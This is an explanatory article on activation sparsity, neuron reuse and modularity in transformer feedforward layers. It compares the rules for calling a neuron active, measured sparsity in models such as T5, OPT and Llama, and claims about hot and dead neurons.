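# Activation sparsity, neuron reuse and modularity in transformer feedforward layers

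## Feedforward neurons and what it means for one to be active

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector of numbers, which a stack of layers updates. Attention heads update a token's vector with information from other tokens, while feedforward layers, also called MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, work on each token's vector separately. A feedforward layer contains thousands of hidden units, called neurons. T5-Base, a fairly small Google model, has 3,072 of them in each of its 24 layers. For any one token, most of these neurons contribute little or nothing to the layer's output, which researchers call activation sparsity.

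Engineers care about activation sparsity because feedforward layers hold most of a current model's parameters (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Prox*), so skipping idle neurons saves time and memory traffic. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a model computes its answers, care because they might be able to study the model part by part if different inputs use different neurons. Both groups need to know which neurons are active, but researchers use "active" in several senses.

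### The layer as a sum of neurons

The vector that a token carries through the model is the residual stream. Each component reads from it and adds its own output back, in the description that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give. In the original design a feedforward layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, write the same computation as a sum:

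MLP(x) = σ(k₁·x) v₁ + σ(k₂·x) v₂ + … + σ(kₙ·x) vₙ

Here x is the input vector and n the number of neurons. Each term is one neuron, and it works in three steps. The dot product kᵢ·x measures how far the input points along the neuron's input weight vector kᵢ. The activation function σ turns that number into the neuron's activation. The activation then scales the output vector vᵢ, and the layer adds up all the scaled vectors. In T5-Base, kᵢ and vᵢ have 768 entries each. (The formula leaves out constant bias terms, which many recent models also lack.)

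The meaning of "neuron" varies slightly between papers. Ferrando and colleagues use the word only for the number that comes out of σ, whereas Li and colleagues use it for the whole term, including the output vector. A neuron with a large activation and a very short output vector hardly changes the layer's output, so the two definitions can lead to different conclusions about which neurons matter.

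Ferrando and colleagues give the usual argument for studying individual neurons rather than other directions in the same space. Without σ, the layer would be two matrices in a row, and one could rotate the hidden space by any amount, undo the rotation in the second matrix, and get the same outputs. There would then be no reason to study single hidden units rather than mixtures of them. Because σ acts on each unit separately, the rotation no longer cancels. This makes single neurons more likely to be meaningful on their own, but doesn't guarantee it.

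### The gated form in current models

Most current models use a layer with one more matrix. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several versions in which each neuron takes two dot products with the input and multiplies them, after passing one of them through σ:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(gᵢ·x) (uᵢ·x) vᵢ

The vector gᵢ is the gate weight vector and uᵢ is the linear input (or "up") vector. The layer is called SwiGLU when σ is SiLU (also called Swish), GEGLU when σ is GELU, and ReGLU when σ is ReLU. Gating adds a third matrix, so Shazeer cut the hidden width from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of parameters constant. Neuron counts from gated and ungated models of the same size are therefore not directly comparable. On held-out text, the log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement,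 but other developers adopted the design. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models with SwiGLU layers.

A ReLU neuron can only add a positive multiple of its output vector, whereas a gated neuron can add or subtract one, depending on the sign of uᵢ·x, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. They also note that flipping the signs of both uᵢ and vᵢ leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. The sign of a gated neuron's activation is therefore partly a convention, and a rule that counts only positive activations would arbitrarily exclude strong contributions.

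Some large models, called mixture-of-experts models, replace the single feedforward network with many smaller ones ("experts") and route each token to a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, routes each token to 8 of 128 experts. Each expert has its own neurons, so Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measure sparsity inside the experts separately from the sparsity produced by routing.

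### Exact zeros and near zeros

ReLU is the function max(0, z). It leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative inputs into exactly zero, so a ReLU neuron with a negative dot product adds nothing to the sum. Before training, about half the neurons output zero for any given input, because random weights produce positive and negative dot products about equally often. Li and colleagues found that training greatly increases the share of zeros.

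GELU is z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below z. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) derives it as the average output of a random switch that lets the input through with probability Φ(z) and otherwise sets it to zero. GELU therefore shrinks negative inputs without setting them to zero. Its output is about −0.16 at z = −1 and about −0.004 at z = −3.

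SiLU, the function inside SwiGLU, is z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and has a similar shape. Its lowest value is about −0.28, at z ≈ −1.28 (*Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). As z becomes more negative, SiLU rises back towards zero, to roughly −0.03 at −5 and −0.0005 at −10. It is below zero for every negative input and reaches zero only in the limit, as *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) proves. A SwiGLU neuron is therefore exactly zero only when one of its two dot products is zero, which almost never happens except through rounding.

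When the gate's dot product in a SiLU neuron is slightly below zero, the neuron still makes a small contribution, with the opposite sign from usual. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which this weakly negative range clearly matters, so they warn against ignoring it and treating SiLU as a slightly smoothed ReLU.

The loss of exact zeros is a design choice, and ReGLU restores them. *ReLU² Wins* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) found that models with ReGLU or squared ReLU performed about as well as SwiGLU models of the same size trained with the same recipe. But most people use SwiGLU, so most measurements on current models need a test of activity other than whether a neuron's value is exactly zero.

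### Rules for calling a neuron active

The oldest rule counts a neuron as active if its activation is not zero. This rule needs no tuning for ReLU. Li and colleagues, for example, call a neuron activated when σ(kᵢ·x) is strictly positive. The same rule would count almost every neuron in a SwiGLU layer as active on every token.

A threshold on magnitude works for any activation function. Zhang and colleagues count a neuron as active if the vector it adds to the layer's output is longer than a threshold ε. To choose ε, they add up the outputs of all the neurons below the threshold and divide the length of that sum by the length of the layer's full output. They take the largest ε that keeps the average ratio under a set bound. Average output size grows with depth in LLaMA-2 7B, the model they examined, so a threshold that suits an early layer may be far too low for a late one. Liu and colleagues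 set a threshold for each layer and apply it to an estimate of the scalar σ(gᵢ·x)(uᵢ·x), ignoring the length of vᵢ. The two methods will rank neurons alike only where the output vectors vᵢ have similar lengths.

In a gated layer, whether a neuron counts as active also depends on which number you threshold. Some acceleration methods use only the gate value σ(gᵢ·x), and others use only uᵢ·x. But the neuron's activation is the product of the two, so a neuron with a large gate value and a near-zero uᵢ·x contributes almost nothing. According to Liu and colleagues, this is why such methods reduce a model's quality when they skip many neurons.

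Top k keeps the k neurons with the largest activations and drops the rest. It is simple, and it gives sets of equal size, which are easier to compare later. But the choice of k fixes the sparsity in advance, so the method cannot measure it. With k = 300 in a layer of 3,000 neurons, sparsity is 90% regardless of the model's activations.

Another option is the top-p rule used by Szatkowski and colleagues, which counts as active the smallest set of neurons whose absolute activations sum to at least a fraction p of the layer's total. The number of active neurons can then vary from token to token, being small when a few neurons dominate and large when activation is spread out.

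A made-up layer of eight neurons illustrates the differences. The neurons' absolute activations are 6, 3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05 and 0, which sum to 10.

| Rule | Active neurons | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Not zero | 1 to 7 | 12.5% |
| Above 0.1 | 1 to 5 | 37.5% |
| Top 2 | 1 and 2 | 75% |
| Smallest set with 90% of the total | 1 and 2 | 75% |
| Smallest set with 95% of the total | 1 to 4 | 50% |

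The layer is the same in every row. Just raising the share from 90% to 95% doubles the number of active neurons, so a sparsity figure is hard to interpret without the rule and cut-off used to compute it.

All these rules measure how much a neuron does, regardless of which outputs it affects. Top attribution instead ranks neurons by their estimated contribution to a particular output, such as the score the model gives to the correct next word. The simplest estimate uses a decomposition that Ferrando and colleagues set out, in which the model's final scores are a linear function of everything its components have added to the residual stream. If w is the vector that converts the final residual stream into the score for one word, a neuron with activation aᵢ contributes aᵢ(vᵢ·w) to that score directly. This estimate treats the model's last normalisation step as a fixed scaling and leaves out what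 later layers do with the neuron's output, which other attribution methods try to capture. In the eight-neuron layer, suppose that v₁ is perpendicular to w. Neuron 1 then contributes nothing directly to that word's score, despite its activation of 6, and neuron 3, with an activation of 0.4, may well rank first.

### Tokens, texts and tasks

A feedforward layer runs once per token, so the basic set of active neurons is for a single token. Researchers often want a set for a whole text or task, which they have to build from many token-level sets.

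Tan, Wu and Monz (2024), in *Neuron Specialization*, use all these levels in a translation model with ReLU layers, with each translation direction as a task. They record which neurons are nonzero for each token, and treat a neuron as active in a sample if it was active on at least one token. They then count the samples in which each neuron was active, and select neurons from the most frequently active downwards until the selection covers 95% of the total count. This resembles the top-p rule, but it adds up how often neurons are active rather than how strongly. A neuron that is barely above zero on one token of every sample therefore scores as high as one that is strongly active on every token.

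The set of neurons active at least once in a text can grow quickly with the number of tokens. If each token independently activated a random 5% of a layer's neurons, a text of 100 tokens would activate 99.4% of the layer at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). If every token activated the same 5%, the text would activate only 5%. The size of a text-level set therefore depends on both how many neurons each token activates and how much those neurons repeat between tokens, so it is not directly comparable with a token-level figure.

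### Sparsity, reuse and grouping

Discussions of sparsity often conflate three properties. Sparsity concerns how many neurons are active for an input, reuse concerns whether the same neurons are active for other inputs, and modularity concerns whether neurons fall into groups that work together and largely apart from other groups. Li and colleagues note that a low share of active neurons is compatible with a small set of neurons being active on every input while the rest never are, and they separately check how often each neuron is active.

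Take eight neurons again, with four inputs and two active neurons for each input. Sparsity is 75% in every row of the following table.

| Pattern | Active sets for the four inputs | Share of inputs on which each neuron is active |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed pair | {1,2}, {1,2}, {1,2}, {1,2} | 100% for neurons 1 and 2, 0% for the rest |
| A new pair each time | {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6}, {7,8} | 25% for all eight |
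| Two recurring pairs | {1,2}, {1,2}, {3,4}, {3,4} | 50% for neurons 1 to 4, 0% for the rest |
| Four neurons, changing partners | {1,2}, {3,4}, {1,3}, {2,4} | 50% for neurons 1 to 4, 0% for the rest |

If the same pair is active on every input, reuse is complete, and an engineer could delete neurons 3 to 8 and lose nothing on these inputs. There is no modularity, since neurons 1 and 2 have no other active group to be separate from. If a new pair is active each time, there is no reuse, and every neuron is needed for one of the inputs. These inputs can't show whether the pairs are modules, because each pair has appeared only once and any four non-overlapping pairs would look the same. More inputs would be needed to learn whether neuron 1 is always active with neuron 2.

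Neurons 1 and 2 are active together on more than one input, as are neurons 3 and 4, and no input activates neurons from both pairs. This is weak evidence that the neurons form groups, but four inputs are too few to tell whether the pattern occurs more often than it would by chance.

The last two rows have the same sparsity and the same frequency for every neuron. The average number of neurons that two inputs share is also the same, two-thirds of a neuron, because the frequencies alone determine it. But in one row the neurons are always active in the same pairs, while in the other the pairs vary from input to input, so we can only distinguish the rows by looking at which neurons are active together.

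## How many neurons are active at once

For one token, the activation sparsity of a layer is

sparsity = 1 − (number of active neurons) / (number of neurons in the layer)

If 83 of the 3,072 neurons in a T5-Base layer are active, that layer is 97.3% sparse. Most papers average this figure over many tokens and all layers. Some give the share of active neurons instead, so "3% active" and "97% sparse" mean the same thing.

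### Sparsity in ReLU models

Li and colleagues tracked sparsity while training T5-Base, with ReLU neurons, to fill in missing spans of web text. At the start, about 50% of activations were nonzero. By the end, the average over all 24 layers had fallen to 2.7%, or about 83 neurons per layer. (The paper's abstract gives an average of 3.0% for the same model.) The densest layer had 12.0% of its neurons active and the sparsest had 1.1%. The training objective did not reward zeros. The percentages were nearly identical on held-out text, so the sparsity isn't limited to text the model was trained on.

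Larger models were sparser. When Li and colleagues varied the width of T5's feedforward layers and kept everything else fixed, the wider models had a lower percentage of active neurons but a higher number of them. As a hypothetical example, a layer of 3,000 neurons might have 90 active (3%) and a layer of 6,000 might have 120 (2%). Deeper models also had a lower percentage of active neurons. Many middle layers of a 32-layer model had fewer than 1% of their neurons active, which happened in none of the shallower models.

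These trends can't be used to predict one model's sparsity from another's. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained a six-layer model with 32,768 neurons in each layer. Its layers are more than ten times as wide as T5-Base's, yet a larger share of its neurons were active per token, averaging 5% and ranging from 2.6% to 7.1%. This may be because the model has fewer layers, but the two models also differ in training and design.

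Which layers are sparsest depends on the model. Li and colleagues found that the first and last few layers were denser than the middle ones, but in Wild and Anderson's model the last two layers were the sparsest, with 2.6% and 3.0% of their neurons active. A measurement from a single layer is therefore a poor estimate of sparsity in the rest of the model.

### Why training produces zeros

Li and colleagues tested three versions of the idea that sparsity comes from some property of the training data. They ran all three tests on a vision transformer, which classifies images, rather than on a language model.

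One experiment tested whether activations are sparse because meaningful labels help a network organise its inputs compactly. It replaced 50%, 70% or all of the labels in a set of 14 million images with random ones. The network became sparser as the share of random labels rose to 70%. When every label was random, some layers became denser, but all of them still had fewer than 10% of their neurons active.

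Training on images made of random pixels again left fewer than 10% of neurons active in every layer, so the sparsity probably doesn't depend on the structure of natural images, which is much simpler than their number of pixels suggests.

Finally, a network with more capacity than it needs might fit its training set with only a few neurons. Li and colleagues removed this possibility by generating an endless supply of random images with random labels, so the network never saw the same example twice and could not fit the data. This change had the largest effect, and about 10% to 20% of neurons were active in some middle layers.

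Even 20% is far below the 50% at the start of training. Real labels, natural images and spare capacity all affect the level of sparsity, but none of them is necessary for it. Because none of these tests used text, they don't show how much the structure of language contributes to T5's 2.7%.

Li and colleagues tentatively attribute sparsity to the training process itself. Their argument concerns a network whose last step is a ReLU layer, with random output vectors as before training. Let pⱼ be the input to neuron j's ReLU, so that the network's output is f = Σⱼ σ(pⱼ) vⱼ, and let the loss be half the squared distance between f and the target y. For a neuron i with pᵢ > 0, the derivative of the loss with respect to pᵢ is

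vᵢ·(f − y) = pᵢ‖vᵢ‖² + Σ σ(pⱼ)(vᵢ·vⱼ) − vᵢ·y

where the sum runs over all the other neurons. Before training, the output vectors average zero and have no relation to one another or to the target, so the last two terms average zero. The first term is always positive. Raising pᵢ therefore increases the loss on average, and gradient descent, which moves against the derivative, lowers it. In other words, an untrained neuron adds noise to the output, and the quickest way to reduce the error is to turn it down. Li and colleagues prove the same result for cross-entropy, the loss that language models normally use.

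The proof covers only the beginning of training, because after the first update the output vectors are no longer independent of the targets. It also doesn't explain why the share of active neurons settles near 3% rather than, say, 30%. Wild and Anderson's measurements are compatible with the proof. In their model, the share of active neurons fell first in the last layer, then in the one before it, and so on down the network in almost perfect order. The proof is about the neurons nearest the output, so one would expect the effect to start there, but Wild and Anderson did not test this explanation.

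### Replacing other activation functions with ReLU

By 2023 many developers had switched from ReLU to GELU or SiLU. In *ReLU Strikes Back*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of switching back. They replaced the activation function with ReLU in Falcon 7B, which uses GELU, and Llama 7B, which uses SiLU in its gate, and trained each model on another 30 billion tokens. They then measured the share of zeros among the neurons' activations, which are the input to the down-projection, the layer's last matrix. This share is the layer's sparsity under the "not zero" rule. OPT 6.7B, which had ReLU from the start, serves as a comparison.

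| Model | Activation function | Zeros | Average accuracy on nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | ReLU (original) | 97% | 59.8% |
| Falcon 7B | GELU (original) | 1% | 66.8% |
| Falcon 7B | ReLU | 94% | 65.2% |
| Llama 7B | SiLU in the gate (original) | 0% | 68.4% |
| Llama 7B | ReLU in the gate | 62% | 67.1% |

The jump from 1% to 94% in the Falcon rows mainly reflects counting only exact zeros as inactive, rather than the model learning to use fewer neurons. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that the numbers entering the activation function had almost the same distribution before and after the extra training. Most of them must already have been negative in the original model, where GELU turned them into small values instead of zeros.

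The same reasoning explains how only 62% of Llama's neurons could be inactive, since fewer of its gate inputs were negative. Probably not all of the remaining 38% matter, because they include neurons whose other dot product is close to zero.

The replacement lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points in Falcon and 1.3 in Llama. The drop was larger on some tasks, such as LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage and Falcon's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 69.2%. Mirzadeh and colleagues expect longer training to narrow the gap, because 30 billion tokens is 3% of what Llama originally trained on.

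They also trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch with each activation function, on 100 billion tokens. The functions all have the form x·s(βx), where s is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Setting β to 1 gives SiLU, about 1.7 approximates GELU, and a very large β approaches ReLU. Accuracy was similar for all the functions, while sparsity rose with β.

### Models with exact zeros in 2026

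Some current models have returned to exact zeros by using squared ReLU, which is zero wherever ReLU is zero. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured sparsity in two of them in order to compress the activations stored during training. In Nemotron-H-8B, which combines feedforward layers with attention and Mamba blocks (an alternative to attention), 92.73% of activations were zero on average. This varied little between batches of text, and the lowest of 256 averaged 91.76%. In Modded-NanoGPT, a much smaller model with 162 million parameters, sparsity rose from about 50% to 82% during training.

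Developers can make activations much sparser by training for sparsity. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, used gated layers with ReLU in the gate and added an L1 penalty to the training loss. The penalty is the average absolute activation over all neurons, tokens and layers, multiplied by a small coefficient. It pushes small activations towards zero as strongly as large ones, so a neuron stays active only where it reduces the prediction error by more than it adds to the penalty.

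Without the penalty, their 1.5-billion-parameter model had on average 911 of 5,632 neurons active per layer, or 16%. With the coefficient they recommend, the average dropped below 30, about half a percent. Accuracy over seven tasks was 46.2%, compared with 46.4% without the penalty. As model size increased from 0.5 to 2 billion parameters, the average number of active neurons under the penalty fell from 39 to 24, and accuracy with and without the penalty never differed by more than 0.3 points. With stronger penalties, performance began to suffer once fewer than 0.5% of neurons were active. The largest of these models trained on only 40 billion tokens, so it is unclear whether the penalty would be as harmless in a model with far more training.

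Although the average is below 30, the number of active neurons varies widely between tokens. In many layers, the token with the most active neurons had more than ten times the layer's average. Fragments of web addresses such as "doi" and "gov" activated the fewest neurons, as did "doesn", after which the next token is nearly certain. Words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated the most. The first few tokens of a text also activated many more neurons than later ones. Cetin and colleagues take this to mean that the model does more computation for tokens that carry more information or have little context before them.

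### How much one can drop from a SwiGLU model

SwiGLU models have almost no activations that are exactly zero, so their sparsity depends on how much error one accepts. The usual procedure is to set small activations to zero, measure how much worse the model becomes, and find the point at which the decline is no longer acceptable.

Liu and colleagues ran a test of this kind under ideal conditions, computing every neuron's full activation and keeping only the largest 30% in each layer. Perplexity (the exponential of the average prediction error) rose by less than 3% in most of the models they tried. A layer of Qwen3-8B has 12,288 neurons, so 30% is about 3,700.

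They link this result to the distribution of the activations, which resembles a Laplace distribution, with a sharp peak at zero and long tails. In an exact Laplace distribution, the largest 30% of values by magnitude account for 87.9% of the sum of squares. The test measures how many neurons one could skip if their activations were known in advance. It doesn't save computation, because one has to compute all the activations before choosing which neurons to skip.

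Szatkowski and colleagues instead fix the acceptable loss in advance. They define a model's critical sparsity as the highest sparsity, under the top-p rule, at which it keeps at least 99% of its original benchmark performance. Critical sparsity tended to rise with model size in the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, and it varied considerably between tasks. In LLaDA-8B, a model that writes by refining a whole passage over several steps, it ranged from 51% on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, to 83% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. LLaDA-8B's average over ten tasks was 68%, which they describe as substantially higher than in ordinary Llama models. They regard their figures as lower bounds, since a rule tuned to each layer might reach higher sparsity.

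The damage grows quickly as the threshold rises. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested TEAL, a method that zeroes small values in an existing model without retraining it. In Llama 3 8B, perplexity rose from 6.75 to 6.88 at 25% sparsity, 8.34 at 50% and 11.62 at 60%. Mistral 7B's perplexity rose less, from 5.49 to 6.90 at 60%. These losses can't be compared directly with the much smaller ones in Liu and colleagues' ideal test, because TEAL also zeroes entries of the feedforward layer's input vector, which are not neurons.

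"Sparsity" in engineering papers can also mean the share of computation saved rather than the share of neurons dropped. CATS ranks neurons by their gate values, so it has to compute the whole gate matrix and can save work only in the other two matrices. Dropping 90% of the neurons therefore saves 60% of the computation, which Liu and colleagues list as 60% sparsity. At that setting, Qwen3-8B's average score fell from 76.1 to 27.6. With their own method, Prox, it scored 73.3 at the same nominal sparsity. Prox first estimates all the activations with little computation, then computes only the promising neurons exactly. By their formula for computation, it saves 60% while dropping only 70% of the neurons. The comparison is fair for someone who wants a faster model, but it doesn't test the two methods with the same number of neurons, because CATS kept 10% of them and Prox kept 30%.

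### A top-k method step by step

Ranking neurons by gate value alone works poorly in an existing model. Yin and Li (2026), in *SGA-Sparse*, found that it works well if one trains the model to rely on it. They start from a finished SwiGLU model and choose how many neurons, k, each layer may use per token. Each layer then works as follows:

1. Compute the gate value σ(gᵢ·x) of every neuron.
2. Rank the neurons by the absolute size of their gate values and keep the top k.
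3. Compute uᵢ·x for these k neurons only, and multiply it by the gate value to get each neuron's activation.
4. Scale the output vectors of the k neurons by their activations and add them up. The other neurons contribute nothing.

Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons per layer, so 75% sparsity leaves 3,584 of them and 85% leaves about 2,150.

Yin and Li keep this selection in place while they train all the model's weights on next-token prediction for about 30 billion tokens. On any one token, only the selected neurons receive an update. A neuron that isn't selected can still be selected on the next token, so the training doesn't permanently remove any neurons.

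The table gives average accuracy over eight multiple-choice and yes/no tasks, with perplexity on Wikipedia text in brackets.

| Model | Original | 75% sparse | 85% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 54.9% (9.7) | 54.7% (12.4) | 54.1% (12.6) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.6% (7.8) | 61.5% (9.6) | 61.2% (9.7) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.7% (6.2) | 66.0% (7.9) | 65.0% (8.1) |

Without the extra training, the same gate ranking reduced the 8B model's accuracy to 51.0% at 75% sparsity and 42.0% at 85%. Training therefore recovers most of the loss. In the 3B model at 85% sparsity, ranking neurons by the gate gave higher accuracy after training than ranking them by the other dot product, which had been ahead by 9.8 points before training. Yin and Li suspect this is because the gate can specialise in choosing neurons while the other dot product carries the values, but they leave the explanation to future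 work.

Sparsity probably harms the models more than the accuracy figures suggest. Perplexity rose by 23–31%, while accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 2.7 points. The original models used for comparison also did not get the additional 30 billion tokens of training. The 1B model's score on one set of science questions rose from 60.4% to 67.4% at 75% sparsity, and dropping neurons is unlikely to have caused that. The new training text may explain some of the change in both accuracy and perplexity. Differences are also larger on harder tests. Raising sparsity from 75% to 85% lowered the 3B model's accuracy by 0.3 points on the eight tasks but by 2.4 points on MMLU, an exam covering school and university subjects.

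Li and colleagues had already trained T5 models with ReLU neurons under a top-k rule from the first step. In these models, 64 neurons per layer were enough to come close to the accuracy of ordinary T5, and T5-Base uses about that many without any limit. Yin and Li's models, by contrast, had to adapt to a limit that was not part of their original training. Each was most accurate near the sparsity it had been retrained with. Accuracy fell when Yin and Li allowed either more or fewer neurons, so activating the neurons that a retrained model leaves out no longer improves its answers.

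## Whether a few neurons do most of the firing

Sparsity figures show how many neurons are active on a token but not which ones. To find out whether the same few are active repeatedly, researchers compute each neuron's activation frequency, the share of tokens on which it is active, over many tokens. They call a neuron hot if its frequency is high across many kinds of input, cold if it is low, and dead if it is never active on the data they examined.

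### Frequencies and the cumulative curve

A layer's average activation frequency equals its average share of active neurons, because both count the same events (one neuron being active on one token) and divide by the number of neurons times the number of tokens. A mean sparsity of 97% therefore means an average frequency of 3%, but the individual frequencies can be spread around that average in many ways. The table shows three made-up layers of ten neurons, each run on 100 tokens.

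| Layer | Tokens on which each neuron is active | Mean sparsity | Share of activations from the two busiest neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 10 for every neuron | 90% | 20% |
| Uneven | 42 for two neurons, 2 for the other eight | 90% | 84% |
| One neuron always active | 100 for one neuron, 0 for the rest | 90% | 100% |

The last column is one point on the cumulative curve. To draw the whole curve, sort the neurons from most to least active, so that f₁ is the highest frequency and fₙ the lowest, and compute

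C(k) = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ) / (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

for every k. Then plot C(k) against k/n, the share of neurons included so far. If all neurons are equally active, the curve is a straight diagonal. The more unequal the frequencies, the more steeply it rises at the start.

If a paper reports that 26% of neurons account for 80% of activations, then 80% of all activation events in the data came from the 26% of neurons that were active most often. This does not imply that those neurons were active on 80% of tokens or produced 80% of the layer's output.

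Sparsity limits how steep the curve can be, because a neuron can be active at most once per token. If a share p of the neurons is active on the average token, it takes at least 0.8p of the neurons to account for 80% of activations. That minimum is 2.4% of the neurons when 3% are active, and 48% when 60% are active.

Cetin and colleagues trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had the same average number of active neurons per layer, 29, but very different numbers of dead neurons, meaning neurons that were inactive for a whole training step of about a million tokens. In the first version, trained with the recommended L1 penalty, over 30% of the neurons were dead. In the second, they moved the gate weights of dead neurons a tenth of the way towards fresh random values after every step. Almost no neurons were dead in this version, and its accuracy was slightly higher. An engineer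 could therefore delete nearly a third of the neurons from the first model but almost none from the second.

### Li and colleagues' test on T5

Li and colleagues checked whether T5's sparsity comes from a small set of neurons that are always active. They ran a pretrained T5-Base on 800 examples of 512 tokens each (409,600 in total) and recorded how often each of the 3,072 neurons in the first encoder layer had an activation above zero.

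A few neurons were active about half the time. Around 93.5% of neurons were active on fewer than 10% of tokens, and 99% were active on more than 1%. None were dead, and the least active neuron was active on about 0.001% of tokens, or roughly four tokens. The other layers looked qualitatively similar.

These differences in how often neurons are active are far too large to be sampling noise. If every neuron had a true frequency of 5%, nearly all the frequencies measured over this many tokens would be within 0.1 percentage points of 5%. However, no small group of neurons is always active while the rest stay silent.

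However, these percentages aren't enough to reconstruct the cumulative curve. About 200 neurons (6.5%) were active on at least 10% of tokens. If no neuron was active much more than half the time, those 200 could account for anywhere from 7% to 78% of all activations, depending on where the frequencies fall within the reported ranges. The test rules out an always-active core in T5, but it doesn't show how unevenly activations are distributed among neurons.

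### The power-law claim

Song, Mi and colleagues (2024) built PowerInfer, a program for running large models on a home computer whose graphics card (GPU) can't hold the whole model. It keeps hot neurons on the GPU and leaves cold ones to the slower main processor. This works well only if a small set of neurons does most of the firing, so they measured the curve itself.

The researchers recorded activations on about a million tokens of Wikipedia and defined hot neurons as the most frequently activated ones that together account for 80% of all activations. The last column of the table is derived from their whole-model figures.

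| Model | Hot neurons in one feedforward layer | Hot neurons in the whole model | Average frequency of a hot neuron relative to a cold one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B (ReLU) | 26% | 17% | 20 times |
| LLaMA2-70B with ReGLU | 43% | 26% | 11 times |
| LLaMA2-70B with SwiGLU | 69% | 75% | 1.3 times |
| All neurons equally active | 80% | 80% | the same |

Because the cut-off is a share of activations, even a model whose neurons all fired equally often would have hot neurons, and they would make up 80% of the total. OPT-30B is far below that figure, but LLaMA2-70B with SwiGLU is not, and neither 69% nor 75% is a small set. The SwiGLU model's hot neurons are active only slightly more often than its cold ones. Song and colleagues describe a small subset of neurons that consistently contributes over 80% of activations. That description is fair for OPT-30B and reasonable for the ReGLU model, but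 it does not fit the SwiGLU model, whose design most current models share.

Part of the reason must be that more neurons count as active in SwiGLU models. In LLaMA2-13B, a smaller model of the same design, Song and colleagues could skip only 43% of neurons per token while keeping the effect on perplexity below 1%. The other 57% were active, so it would take at least 46% of the neurons to account for 80% of activations, even if the same neurons fired on every token. A stricter rule for calling a neuron active would allow a smaller hot set.

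Even in OPT-30B, the term "hot" may overstate how often these neurons fire. Song and colleagues give the model's sparsity as 97%, so its neurons are active on 3% of tokens on average. If 17% of the neurons account for 80% of activations, those hot neurons are active on about 14% of tokens on average, and the rest on about 0.7%. This fits the pattern in T5. However, the result depends heavily on the sparsity figure. Song and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate that about 80% of OPT-30B's neurons are inactive, which would raise the hot neurons' average to 94%. The higher sparsity is more plausible, since Mirzadeh and colleagues also measured 97% in OPT 6.7B.

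A power law is a specific kind of inequality in which a neuron's frequency falls in proportion to some fixed power of its rank. For example, each doubling of the rank might halve the frequency. In many other skewed distributions, 17% of neurons would also account for 80% of activations, so these figures don't establish a power law.

The whole-model figures also combine inequality between neurons in the same layer with inequality between layers. In OPT-30B's first 24 layers, fewer than 1% of neurons are active, so a neuron can rank as hot in the whole model partly because it is in a layer where more neurons are active. This would explain why the whole-model figure is lower than the single-layer figure in two of the models.

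### Model size and dead neurons

Zhang and colleagues used Song and colleagues' method to draw the same curves for more models. The two papers share two authors, so this is not a fully independent check. Zhang and colleagues trained four models with 1.3 billion parameters each, using SwiGLU, ReLU, ReGLU and squared ReLU, and found no clear group of hot neurons in any of them. They also examined existing models with about 7 billion parameters and found hot neurons in some layers of each. In the lower layers of the OPT model, the busiest 20% of neurons accounted for more than 80% of activations.

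Zhang and colleagues say they don't fully understand the difference, and suggest that 1.3 billion parameters may be too few for hot neurons to appear. But the models also differed in training, because Zhang and colleagues trained all the small ones themselves on the same 100 billion tokens, whereas other developers trained the larger ones with their own data and methods. To separate the effects of size and training, researchers would need to train models of different sizes with the same data and methods.

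In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024) studied the OPT family of models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They used more than 20 million tokens of varied text, including Wikipedia, Reddit, code, mathematics problems, court opinions and medical abstracts. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of neurons were never active. Larger models had more of these "dead" neurons, and their other neurons were active less often.

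Nearly all the dead neurons were in the first half of the network. In the layers with the most dead neurons, the living neurons were also active most rarely. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mainly process shallow patterns, such as particular words. There are relatively few of these, so in a wide layer many of them can have their own neuron, which is active only when its pattern occurs. Later layers represent far more concepts than they have neurons, so most neurons there have to represent several.

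Dead neurons steepen the cumulative curve even when the other neurons are equally active. If 70% of a layer's neurons are dead and the remaining 30% are equally active, 24% of the neurons account for 80% of activations, close to the 26% that Song and colleagues found in a layer of OPT-30B. Some of the inequality in OPT may therefore come from neurons that are never active rather than from a few very active ones. Dead neurons may also explain why the lower layers of the OPT model stood out in Zhang and colleagues' curves. Engineers can delete dead neurons, but they have to keep rarely active ones for the inputs that activate them.

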